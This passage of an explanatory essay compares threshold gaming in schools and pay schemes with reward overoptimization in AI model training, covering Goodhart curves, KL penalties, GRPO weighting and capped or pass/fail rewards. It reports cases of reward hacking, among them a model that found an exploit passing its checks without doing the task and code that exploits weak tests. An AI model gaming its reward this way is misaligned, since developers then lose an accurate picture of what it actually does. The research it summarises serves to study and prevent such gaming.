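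Students cannot aim for a score this precisely, but a teacher marking an essay can find the one or two extra points a student needs. The rules also made this easier by requiring schools to mark maths and science papers a second time if the score fell just short of passing.

Even honest second marking can create a spike if teachers re-mark only the papers that just failed. Suppose 100 papers are two points short of the pass mark, and a careful second reader would raise a quarter of them by at least two points and lower another quarter. Then 25 students move from failing to passing. Nobody re-marks the papers that only just passed, so none move the other way. The teachers have followed the rules and given the marks they thought were right, but the histogram now has a surplus just above the pass mark and a shortage just below it.

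The state ended this second marking in 2011, and New York City then arranged for teachers to mark papers from other schools. The pile-up disappeared after these reforms, even though the pass mark remained and students had as much reason to reach it as before. If students' effort or the state's conversion of raw points into final scores had caused the pile-up, a change of marker should not have removed it. This is very strong evidence that marking within the school was responsible.

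Dee and his colleagues found no sign that pressure from school ratings or teacher bonuses explained the manipulation. Teachers more likely wanted to help particular students graduate. An analyst who saw the spike could have correctly identified the cutoff as the cause but wrongly assumed that schools were protecting their ratings. That analyst might have recommended changing the ratings, which would not have solved the problem.

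The reforms also let researchers estimate how a few extra points affected students. Having a score inflated past the cutoff raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points and lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by about 10. The researchers attribute the first effect to the points keeping weaker students from dropping out, and the second to stronger students moving on without properly learning the basics. Raising the scores was gaming because it defeated the purpose of the exam, but it left some students much better off.

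### Would a straight line stop the lying?

Michael Jensen, an economist who wrote widely about executive pay, thought that companies should get rid of such cutoffs. In *Paying People to Lie* (2003), he argued that managers who are paid for meeting a budget lie while negotiating it, to get an easy target, and later manipulate the results to reach that target. Senior managers then lack the honest forecasts they need to coordinate the business.

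Jensen proposed keeping budgets for planning but no longer using them to set pay. Each manager's pay would rise in a straight line with results, with no jump at the target and no cap. He claimed that a purely linear formula gives people no incentive to lie or game the system. He also believed the change could sometimes raise productivity by 50% to 100%, but acknowledged that there was little evidence on what the existing systems cost.

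He is right about several important kinds of gaming. With a constant commission of 5%, the software salesperson would lose $10,000 by giving a $200,000 discount to bring a deal forward. Managers also have no reason to bargain for an easy budget if their pay does not depend on it.

But linear pay still rewards overstatement. At a 5% commission, a fake order for $10,000 earns the salesperson $500 whether they have sold nothing or $5 million. Jensen's formula removes the very large reward for lying near the target but adds a small one at all other sales levels.

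Whether a threshold or a linear reward produces more dishonesty depends on how steeply the linear reward rises, how many people are tempted and how easily they can be caught. The evidence is thin. Cadsby, Song and Tapon found less cheating when they paid per word, but a higher payment per word might have produced more. Oyer and Larkin had no comparable salespeople on a constant commission. Little depended on the average at the 14 English trusts, and New York changed who marked the exams but not the reward.

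Having an outsider keep the records should work against both problems. If New York had rewarded each additional point instead of a pass, teachers might have added two points to every paper. The average would then have fallen by two points when other schools took over the marking, revealing a distortion that a search for bunching would miss.

To test Jensen's claim directly, researchers could pay several groups different amounts per unit, with no target, and compare what each group reported with a record it could not alter. They could give another group a target and the same average pay to see whether the total overstatement was larger with a target or without one.

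## Comparing a spike with the effect of a continuous training reward

An experiment that rewarded every unit and set no target would test Jensen's claim. Developers do something close to this when they train an AI model on a continuous score. They decide how hard to train, they can keep every answer, and in some studies they compare the score with a second measure not used in training. The results show how a reward without a cutoff can go wrong, but it is harder to say how much this has in common with gaming at a threshold.

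### How training raises a score

A *reward model* is a program that gives each answer a number. To build one, developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, ask people which they prefer, and adjust the program until the preferred answers tend to score higher. In the usual version, which Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) describe in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

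1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%.

Developers can use these scores without changing the AI model through *best-of-n sampling*, in which the model writes n answers to each question and the developers keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Either way, improving a score from 4 to 5 counts as much as improving it from 3 to 4. There is no passing score, so the reward sets no point at which training should stop.

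Researchers usually describe how far a model has moved from its starting point by its *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, define it as the sum, over all possible answers, of

P × ln(P/Q),

where P is the probability of an answer after training and Q is its probability before. If nothing has changed, the sum is zero. If a model used to give two answers equally often and now gives one of them 90% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.9 ln(1.8) + 0.1 ln(0.2), or about 0.37. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly, from 0.19 for two answers to 5.9 for 1,000.

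Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to penalize the model for moving away from the original model. They do this because the reward model learned from answers like the original model's, and its scores are less reliable for very different answers.

### True reward rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much they could optimize against a reward model before results on the true goal got worse. Asking people to judge answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimized against the small ones, and checked the results with the large one.

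With d for the square root of KL divergence, they found that the change in true reward followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

A larger α means a larger early gain, and a larger β makes the gain fade sooner. The table shows the values of both formulas for invented coefficients.

| d | Best-of-n, α = 1, β = 0.1 | Reinforcement learning, α = 1, β = 0.5 |
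|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 (peak) |
| 5 | 2.5 (peak) | 1.0 |
| 7.4 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | −1.5 |

Because the coefficients differ, the table doesn't show which method is better. The best-of-n peak is also far out of practical reach, since d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers to each question. But Gao and colleagues did observe this rise and fall, while the proxy score kept rising past the peak.

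The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fitted when they tested it on up to 60,000. This is much better evidence than a curve fitted to data they had already seen. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true reward held up better.

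Later work confirms the general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model, although a quadratic in d fits about as well. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used best-of-n sampling with a small language model on school maths problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had dropped to 71.5% by the time the model was sampling 512 answers per problem. On harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

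The pattern also appears outside text. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that turn images and instructions into actions. As the number of candidates grew, selection increasingly favoured those whose predicted scores were too high.

The true reward does not always fall, however. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that under best-of-n sampling and some similar methods, the true reward has at most one turning point, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

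The main revision concerns the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)).

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of human comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 8.7, so moving the model beyond a KL divergence of 8.7 cannot raise the limit on the gain. Ten times as many comparisons would raise that limit by only about 12%. The safe distance therefore differs between models, and collecting more data extends it slowly.

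The experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the peak true reward grew roughly as the formula predicts. For the smallest reward model, a logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root of a logarithm, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

Collecting new comparisons during training also helps. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments with a single round of training, the true reward fell below its starting level beyond a KL divergence of about 200. They then repeatedly gathered preferences on the model's latest answers and retrained the reward model. After four rounds, the true reward stayed positive even at large KL divergences, but some overoptimization remained.

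### Why the true reward can fall

Random errors in the scores are not enough to explain a fall in true quality. Suppose each score is the true quality of an answer plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. On average, half of any gain in score is then a gain in quality. The score overstates the improvement, but answers with higher scores are still better on average.

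*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why training on a proxy reward can first raise the true reward and then lower it. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.) The paper describes a model's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation. Total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies. The possible behaviours form a shape with flat faces, because no frequency can be negative and doing more of one thing leaves less room for others. At first, training moves through the inside of the shape in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If that direction is reasonably close to the one that raises the true reward fastest, both rewards rise. When training reaches a face, it can only slide along it, which may raise the proxy while lowering the true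 reward.

Suppose a chatbot's answers can contain up to ten sentences, each offering either explanation or encouragement. Users value a sentence of explanation at 2 and one of encouragement at 1, but the reward model reverses these values. If answers start out very short, training raises the score fastest by adding two encouraging sentences for each explanatory one. When the answers are full, they contain on average 3.3 sentences of explanation and 6.7 of encouragement, and are worth 13.3 to users. After that, the score can rise only if encouragement replaces explanation. By the end of training, all ten sentences are encouragement, the score has risen from 16.7 to 20, and the value to users has fallen from 13.3 to 10. The teacher in Holmström and Milgrom's model who abandons untested skills has a similar problem, since her working week is also limited.

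Karwowski and colleagues tested many combinations of small simulated worlds and imperfect rewards, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Their rule for stopping early requires a limit on how far the imperfect reward can differ from the true one. It prevented the fall every time, but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

Scoring errors can cause a fall without any such limit on behaviour if their distribution is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. As a rough illustration, suppose answers vary evenly in quality from 0 to 10, and the reward model scores them correctly except for one in every thousand, which gets a random bonus of hundreds of points. A single answer has an average quality of 5. The best-scoring of ten has an average quality of about 9.0, and the best-scoring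 of 100 about 9.4. With 1,000 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one has a bonus, and the average quality of the top-scoring answer drops to about 6.8. With 10,000 answers, the top-scoring answer almost always has a bonus, and its average quality is back to about 5.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove related results for strict selection in general. With normally distributed errors, the goal keeps improving as selection gets stricter, although the measure slowly becomes less informative among the top candidates. If the goal has a fixed range and the errors are heavy-tailed, the goal rises and then falls sharply towards its level without selection. In that case, even a measure that has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal may be unsafe for selecting fewer than about the top 14% of candidates.

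A KL penalty may not prevent this. Suppose the original model gives a certain answer once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 10,000. If training makes the model give that answer 1% of the time, the average score rises by about 100, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08, which is less than the divergence from picking the better of two answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, the proxy reward can rise without limit with almost no KL divergence, while the true reward stays at its starting level. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that a different penalty can rule out this unlimited rise for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

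However, when Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. If those two are typical, extreme independent errors are probably not the usual reason for the fall. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra length no longer helps.

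Errors of this kind depend on the answer. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that such dependence can matter a great deal. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, optimizing the measure still improves the goal. But in an example where the largest errors occur in the worst cases, selecting strictly on the measure drives the goal to its minimum.

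### How the two kinds of distortion differ

In the cost model, a threshold reward of 50 moves the ten agents just below the cutoff, and a continuous reward moves everyone by the same amount. Training a model falls between the two. As Khalaf and colleagues explain, the ideal result under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every answer by e^(score/penalty weight), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. With a penalty weight of 0.5, an answer that scores one point higher than another becomes 7.4 times as likely, relative to that other answer, as it was before. Training affects every answer, but the top-scoring ones gain most. Best-of-100 sampling selects an answer from the top 1% of scores 63% of the time. The distortion is concentrated, as it is with a threshold, but among the highest scores instead of around a fixed line.

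Agents facing a threshold stop when they reach it, and people on a continuous reward stop when the extra reward no longer justifies the effort or risk. A hospital manager, for example, gets tired or worries about an audit. Training has no such deterrent unless the developer adds one. Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most of their experiments, and when they did use the penalty, it had much the same effect on true reward as stopping early. So overoptimization can go so far partly because the reward has no cutoff and partly because training has no deterrent by default.

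A spike can reveal a distortion without any measure of the true goal, as long as the results would otherwise have been smooth. A trained model's scores only move upwards, as they would if its answers had improved. In the table above, the best-of-n curve gives the same true reward, 1.6, at d = 2 and at d = 8, although the model has moved much further by d = 8 and its proxy score is higher. Unlike hospital analysts, developers can run the original model on the same questions and see exactly what training changed, but they need another measure to tell whether the change was an improvement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends human judgments that the training did not use, among other checks. Another textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), warns that too much training can make answers wordy, flattering or rigid even when no measure shows a problem.

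Yu and colleagues found a partial substitute for a true measure. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal calculations on ordinary answers. Its predictions are worse for unusual answers, so they subtracted the prediction error from each score. This raised accuracy at 512 answers from 71.5% to 81.1% on the maths problems and from 1.7% to 11.0% on the harder tasks, where ignoring the reward model altogether gave 22.1%. The method can pick out suspicious scores without correct answers, but the researchers needed correct answers to show that it worked.

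More pressure is also harder to define in training. With a threshold, a larger reward brings in cases from further away. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, doubling every score would probably change very little, because the usual training software adjusts for the scale. More pressure could mean more training steps, more candidate answers or a larger KL divergence, and these measures do not always agree. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar effect, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. Even with one method, *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found severe overoptimization in a model with 2.8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) at KL divergences where neither a smaller model nor a larger one collapsed.

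### Predicting a continuous effect from a spike

Despite these differences, a spike might help predict the effect of a continuous reward, because we can use it to estimate the cost of moving a result. If the farthest any result moved to earn a reward of 50 was 10 units, then moving 10 units must have cost about 50. If the cost is quadratic, moving a result d units costs d²/2, and a continuous reward of 0.5 per unit should move every result by half a unit.

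A result about model training gives the quadratic form some support. The limit that Aouad and colleagues prove also implies that, when σ = 1, raising the true reward by g units requires a KL divergence of at least g²/2. If training includes a KL penalty, the penalty for improvement in their model therefore rises at least as fast as the cost in the cost model. But the developer chooses the size of the penalty, so it cannot be estimated from a spike in hospital data.

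Even within one institution, the prediction depends on assumptions we cannot check from the spike. Every row of this table fits a spike of ten cases and a threshold reward of 50.

| Density without the reward | Cost of moving d units | Farthest case | Predicted shift at 0.5 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 case per unit | d²/2 | 10 units | 0.5 |
| 2 cases per unit | 2d² | 5 units | 0.125 |
| 1 case per 2 units | d²/8 | 20 units | 2 |
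| 1 case per unit | 5d | 10 units | 0 |
| 1 case per unit | 32 + 0.18d² | 10 units | 0 |

The first three rows differ only because nobody can observe how many cases would have been near the cutoff without the target. This is the central problem in the dispute over tax elasticities. If the density is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, the predicted shift varies by a factor of sixteen.

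The last row has a fixed cost of 32, which is more than any single case can gain from a continuous reward of 0.5 per unit. But if somebody altered all 100 records at once and the fixed cost applied only once, the records would together gain about 35 before subtracting it, and each would move by 1.4 units. The same spike is therefore compatible with either no effect or an effect nearly three times the original prediction.

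Some ways of changing a result are also available only near the cutoff. New York's teachers had no reason to re-mark a paper that had passed easily, and the alerts in English emergency departments were meant for patients approaching four hours. The effort needed to hurry one of those patients is a poor guide to the effort needed to save a minute for somebody who has been there for forty minutes or nine hours.

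The prediction also assumes that the available methods stay the same, but a model can find new ones during training. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model trained with a pass/fail reward eventually passed 86% of the checks it was trained on. Its success on the real task peaked at 49% after about 100 steps, then fell to 12%. The model had found an exploit that satisfied the checks without doing the task. Its written reasoning at first described the resulting answers as correct, but later described them as failing the task and still able to pass. An estimate of the harm from cheating based on the first 100 steps would have been far too low.

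Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their curves might no longer hold once models could deliberately manipulate the reward. Institutions also learn new methods, as the New Zealand hospital did when it opened a short-stay unit, but building a ward takes longer than running a few hundred training steps.

If a spike comes from false records, somebody can falsify those records, and a large enough continuous reward could give them a reason to do so. An analyst can therefore reasonably recommend outside record-keeping before a hospital switches from a threshold to an average, without claiming to know how large the distortion would be.

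### Why the known cases may mislead

Most of the institutional cases described so far involve thresholds, but this is weak evidence that thresholds cause most gaming, because threshold gaming is easier to find. A spike shows up in ordinary administrative data, while finding gaming under a continuous reward usually takes extra data. Researchers with a bunching estimator will also naturally look for rewards with cutoffs.

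Suppose 100 institutions have threshold rewards and another 100 have continuous ones, and 30 in each group game their results. If researchers detect 60% of the gaming under threshold rewards and 10% under continuous ones, they will find 18 threshold cases and three continuous ones. Threshold rewards will then account for 86% of the known cases but only half of the actual ones. To correct the count, researchers would need both detection rates, which nobody knows.

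Research on AI training has a different bias, because experimenters often choose small reward models and optimize well past the peak in order to see the true reward fall. A developer who stops early or retrains the reward model may never reach that point. The 19.3% that Karwowski and colleagues report is less affected by this bias, because they varied the environments systematically and also counted the cases without a fall. However, they studied small simulated worlds rather than commercial models.

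Researchers could do something similar with institutions by drawing a random sample of incentive schemes, some with cutoffs and some without, and auditing each scheme's results against records that the institution does not control. They would have to choose the schemes before looking at any histograms.

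## Pass/fail and capped rewards in model training

When a program can check an answer, as it often can in maths and coding, developers commonly train on a pass/fail reward instead of a continuous score. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on checkable answers as a standard way to improve a language model's reasoning.

Many laboratories mix the two kinds of reward. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI did so when training its model of that name. In maths, the model received a reward of one if its answer matched the reference answer and zero otherwise. In instruction-following exercises, it received one only if it met every constraint in the prompt. For code, the institute tried both a reward of one for passing every test and a reward equal to the share of tests passed. Another language model scored ordinary conversation from zero to one,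 because no program can check it. About four-fifths of the roughly 105,000 training questions were in the three subjects that a program could check. The institute also dropped the KL penalty and reported that this caused no overoptimization.

In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia describes training a model to repair software. The reward depended only on whether the repair passed hidden tests. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, a model grades the answers against a written rubric.

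A pass/fail check avoids the errors of a reward model, but a bad answer can still pass. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of code that exploits weak tests. Nvidia worried that its model would copy the correct repair from the software's version history, so the company deleted the later versions and blocked commands that could download them. A copied repair would have earned the full reward without teaching the model to repair software.

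### How the algorithm weights each question

All three laboratories used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close relative of it. It compares a model's answers to the same question with one another:

1. The model writes several answers to one question, often eight or sixteen.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward of one or zero.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward.
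4. It divides the results by the group's standard deviation, which gives each answer a weight.
5. It makes answers with positive weights more likely and answers with negative weights less likely, in proportion to the weights.

If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets a weight of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. In general, if a share p of G answers passes, the weights add up to

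2G√(p(1 − p)),

ignoring their signs. Some developers leave out the division in step 4, and the total is then 2Gp(1 − p).

| Correct answers out of 8 | Weight on each correct answer | Weight on each wrong answer | Total, ignoring signs | Total without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 6.9 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 8 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 | 1.75 |
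| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

The model learns most from questions it gets right about half the time, and nothing from questions whose eight answers are all right or all wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the change to the model from one question is the group's standard deviation multiplied by a term for how the correct answers differ from the wrong ones. The totals in the table are therefore a good guide to the size of the change if that second term is similar across questions.

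The division spreads training more evenly across questions. With it, a question the model answers correctly only once gets 66% of the weight of one it answers correctly half the time, compared with 44% without it. The Allen Institute left the division out because it considered the extra weight on very easy and very hard questions a bias. But that weight can help. When Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 questions, the success rate on the hardest quarter reached 99% with the division and 88% without it. Their simulation treated each question separately, whereas in a real model getting better at one question might help with another.

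Groups without a signal are common. Bay and Yearick took 215,608 maths problems with known success rates for one language model, and calculated that the model's eight answers would be all right or all wrong on 44% of them. Many developers discard these groups and replace them with mixed ones.

### Borderline questions and borderline pupils

GRPO concentrates on borderline questions, much as schools judged by their share of proficient pupils can concentrate on those near the pass mark. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that questions the model finds very hard or very easy get less weight, whether or not GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. No published work appears to compare this pattern with the one in schools. The similarity is structural and isn't evidence that the two patterns share a cause.

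Teachers choose whom to help, and they can still teach a pupil who is certain to fail this year's exam. The algorithm's weights instead follow from arithmetic. It subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, so eight identical rewards all become zero. If every answer fails, the rewards contain no information about which answer was better.

Developers do choose the questions, and they often choose borderline ones. For its smaller model, the Allen Institute removed questions that the model already answered correctly more than 62.5% of the time. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) describes keeping most questions only if the model got between one and six of eight attempts right. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) describes a method for targeting a 50% success rate by restarting the model partway through some of its earlier attempts.

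A question that gives no training signal now may give one later. If a model gets a question right 1% of the time, a group of eight answers has only an 8% chance of including a correct one. If practice on other questions raises that success rate to 20%, the chance that the group contains both right and wrong answers rises to 83%. Developers who permanently discard hard questions at the start can lose this benefit, which is one reason to repeat the selection as the model improves. A school can't revisit its choices in the same way, because a pupil it neglects in eighth grade will have moved on by the time anyone reconsiders.

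Another difference is that schools exist to serve their pupils, whereas a developer can ignore a maths problem without making anyone worse off, as long as the model learns the same skill from another problem.

### Partial credit and its side effects

Polikoff's proposed index would give schools partial credit for pupils below proficiency, and developers can similarly give models partial credit for inexact answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three rewards for a small model that answers questions using a search tool. One rewarded only exact matches with the reference answer. Another gave partial credit for shared words, so "President Barack Obama" would score 0.8 if the reference answer was "Barack Obama". The exact-match reward did worst in all three repetitions, even when the researchers measured success by exact matches. This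 is probably because a small model rarely matches exactly, which leaves many groups of answers with no training signal.

But extra rewards can also create a training signal unrelated to correctness. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) studied a small model learning school maths with a penalty for long answers. When all the answers in a group were wrong, the shortest got the highest reward. GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If seven wrong answers each lose 0.02 for length and the eighth loses only 0.01, the eighth gets a weight of 2.65, the same as a single correct answer among eight would get.

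Accuracy started at about 72% and fell to between 0% and 25% within 40 steps. In one run the answers shrank to a single token (a word or part of a word). Discarding groups with identical total rewards didn't help, because the length penalty made nearly all the totals differ. Accuracy rose to about 75% when the researchers instead discarded groups whose answers had all passed or all failed the maths check. A similar extra reward for formatting caused no collapse, although the researchers tried each version only once.

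### Why there is usually no spike

Bunching requires a quantity that varies on both sides of a cutoff, and a pass/fail reward does not provide one. If the correct answer to a maths problem is 42, an answer of 41 is not a near miss that a little more effort would turn into a pass. A histogram of the rewards has only two bars, and training makes the bar for passes taller whether the model has learned maths or found a flaw in the checker.

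The exceptions are rewards that depend on length or time. Some of the coding tests for Olmo 3 were there to fail programs that ran too slowly. *HMPO* (2026) proposes a reward that depends on the length of the answer. A correct answer of n tokens earns

the smaller of 1 and cos(πn/2b) + λ

if n is below a budget b, and nothing otherwise. With b = 1,000 and λ = 0.2, answers of up to about 410 tokens earn the full reward. The reward then falls to about 0.2 just before 1,000 tokens and drops to zero at 1,000. There is a kink at 410 and a notch at 1,000.

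Even here, the pattern may differ from the one in hospitals. Suppose a simpler rule gives a reward of 1 to any answer under 1,000 tokens, and lengths were originally spread evenly from zero to 2,000. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every rewarded answer by the same factor. With a penalty weight of 0.5, 88% of answers would be under the limit, but their lengths would still be spread evenly from zero to 1,000. The histogram would drop sharply at the limit but show no bunching just below it.

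In a hospital, the patients closest to the threshold are the easiest to move across it. In this model of training, however, a 100-token answer earns as much as a 990-token one and is just as easy to reinforce. Bunching just under the 1,000-token limit would make sense if longer answers were more often correct, because the model would then gain by using most of its allowance. Real training might also cause bunching by gradually shortening all answers until most were under the limit. Analysts should therefore test for a jump in the distribution of answer lengths at the limit, as well as measuring the excess mass close to it.

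The available measurements are mostly averages. *LACONIC* (2026) set budgets of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, and the average answer length quickly fell below the budget and stayed near it. *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026) describes training a robot's language model with limits of about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. All three limits shortened answers, and the tightest substantially harmed performance on complex reasoning.

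No published study appears to show the distribution of lengths on both sides of such a limit. An average of 1,000 tokens could mean that nearly every answer is close to 1,000, or that half are 500 and half are 1,500. Developers have the length of every answer and could easily plot the distribution. They would need to separate answers that the software cut off at the limit, because these would create a spike with or without a reward.

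Researchers could also change the form of the reward. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) describes one version that penalizes any departure from a target length and another that penalizes only answers above it. The first should draw answers towards the target from both sides, while the second should mainly shorten those above it. If the histograms differed in this way, the reward would be the most likely cause.

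### Grading that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pass/fail grading also rewards models for stating plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations, when they don't know the answer. If "I don't know" earns zero, the same as a wrong answer, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score.

Suppose a model can correctly answer 600 of 1,000 questions and would guess right on 10% of the others. If it responds "I don't know" to the other 400, it scores 600 and makes no false statements. If it guesses, it scores 640 and makes 360 false statements. A ranking by accuracy would place the model higher if it guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for expressing uncertainty.

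Their argument is mainly about the tests that developers use to compare models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, acknowledges that these tests do not directly cause hallucinations. But developers may favour training methods that raise scores on them.

A pass/fail training reward has a more direct effect. Suppose a model answers a hard question eight times, with four answers of "I don't know", three wrong guesses and one lucky guess. Under GRPO, the lucky guess gets a weight of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, so training discourages admitting ignorance as much as giving a false answer. If the purpose is to give users reliable information, guessing is a form of gaming, but it doesn't produce bunching at a threshold.

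Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the deduction is nine points. If the model is 95% confident, its expected score from answering is 0.95 − (0.05 × 9), or 0.5 points. At 80% confidence the expected score is −1, so the model does better to say that it doesn't know.

This rule creates a new cutoff at 90% confidence, but the cutoff is a kink. A model that is exactly 90% sure has an expected score of zero whether it answers or not, so small errors in judging its own confidence lower its expected score only slightly. The later *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), recommends adding such stated penalties to existing tests, because specialised hallucination tests rarely get much attention.

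Some developers already reward restraint in training. Nvidia rewarded one of its models for declining to answer when uncertain, and kept adjusting the reward to balance accuracy against false answers. If the reward were too large, the model could get more reward by declining questions it would probably have answered correctly.

### Whether a cap limits the distortion

A pass/fail reward cannot exceed one, and developers can similarly cap a continuous score. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that a lower cap reduced reward hacking, the usual name for gaming by a model in training. Strengthening the KL penalty had a similar effect; it lowered the proxy reward, but the model's answers won more comparisons.

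A cap works well against rare, very large scoring errors. Suppose again that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10, but about ten of 10,000 answers get a large false bonus, so the top-scoring answer has an average quality of about 5. If the developer caps scores at 9 and picks at random among the answers at the cap, the pool contains about 1,000 good answers and only about ten with a bonus. The average quality of the chosen answer rises to about 9.5.

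The cap prevents a false answer from earning more reward than a good one, but the false answer can still earn as much. A model that learns to produce false answers easily can therefore substitute them for good ones without losing reward. This happened with the model that learned to satisfy its pass/fail checks without doing the task.

A hard cap on reward can stop training, much as people can stop trying to raise a score once it reaches a threshold. When all eight answers to a question reach the cap, their rewards are identical, and GRPO, which learns from differences between those rewards, has nothing to reinforce. But the cap limits only how high the score goes, and the model may have reached it by gaming.

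A reward that flattens gradually may not stop GRPO from pushing it higher. If eight answers score 0.991, 0.992 and so on up to 0.998, dividing by the standard deviation gives them the same weights as scores of 1 to 8. The experiments with ceilings used an older algorithm, PPO, which does not rescale the rewards for each question separately, so their results may not apply to GRPO unless the developer leaves out the division.

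The shape of the reward below the ceiling also matters. In the same experiments, a reward worked better if it rose steeply around the original model's scores and then levelled off. One curve was closer to a threshold, nearly flat at first and then rising abruptly to a flat top. With this curve, the model learned more slowly at the start, and reward hacking appeared later in training. This shows that a flat top does not always prevent gaming, though a single curve is not strong evidence against thresholds in general.

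A reward ceiling is useful only if it is low enough that most answers reaching it are still good. Developers need a second measure of quality to find that level, and they may have to find it again as models improve. Nvidia found that larger and more capable models increasingly exploited weaknesses in its reward models, and responded by training a larger reward model.
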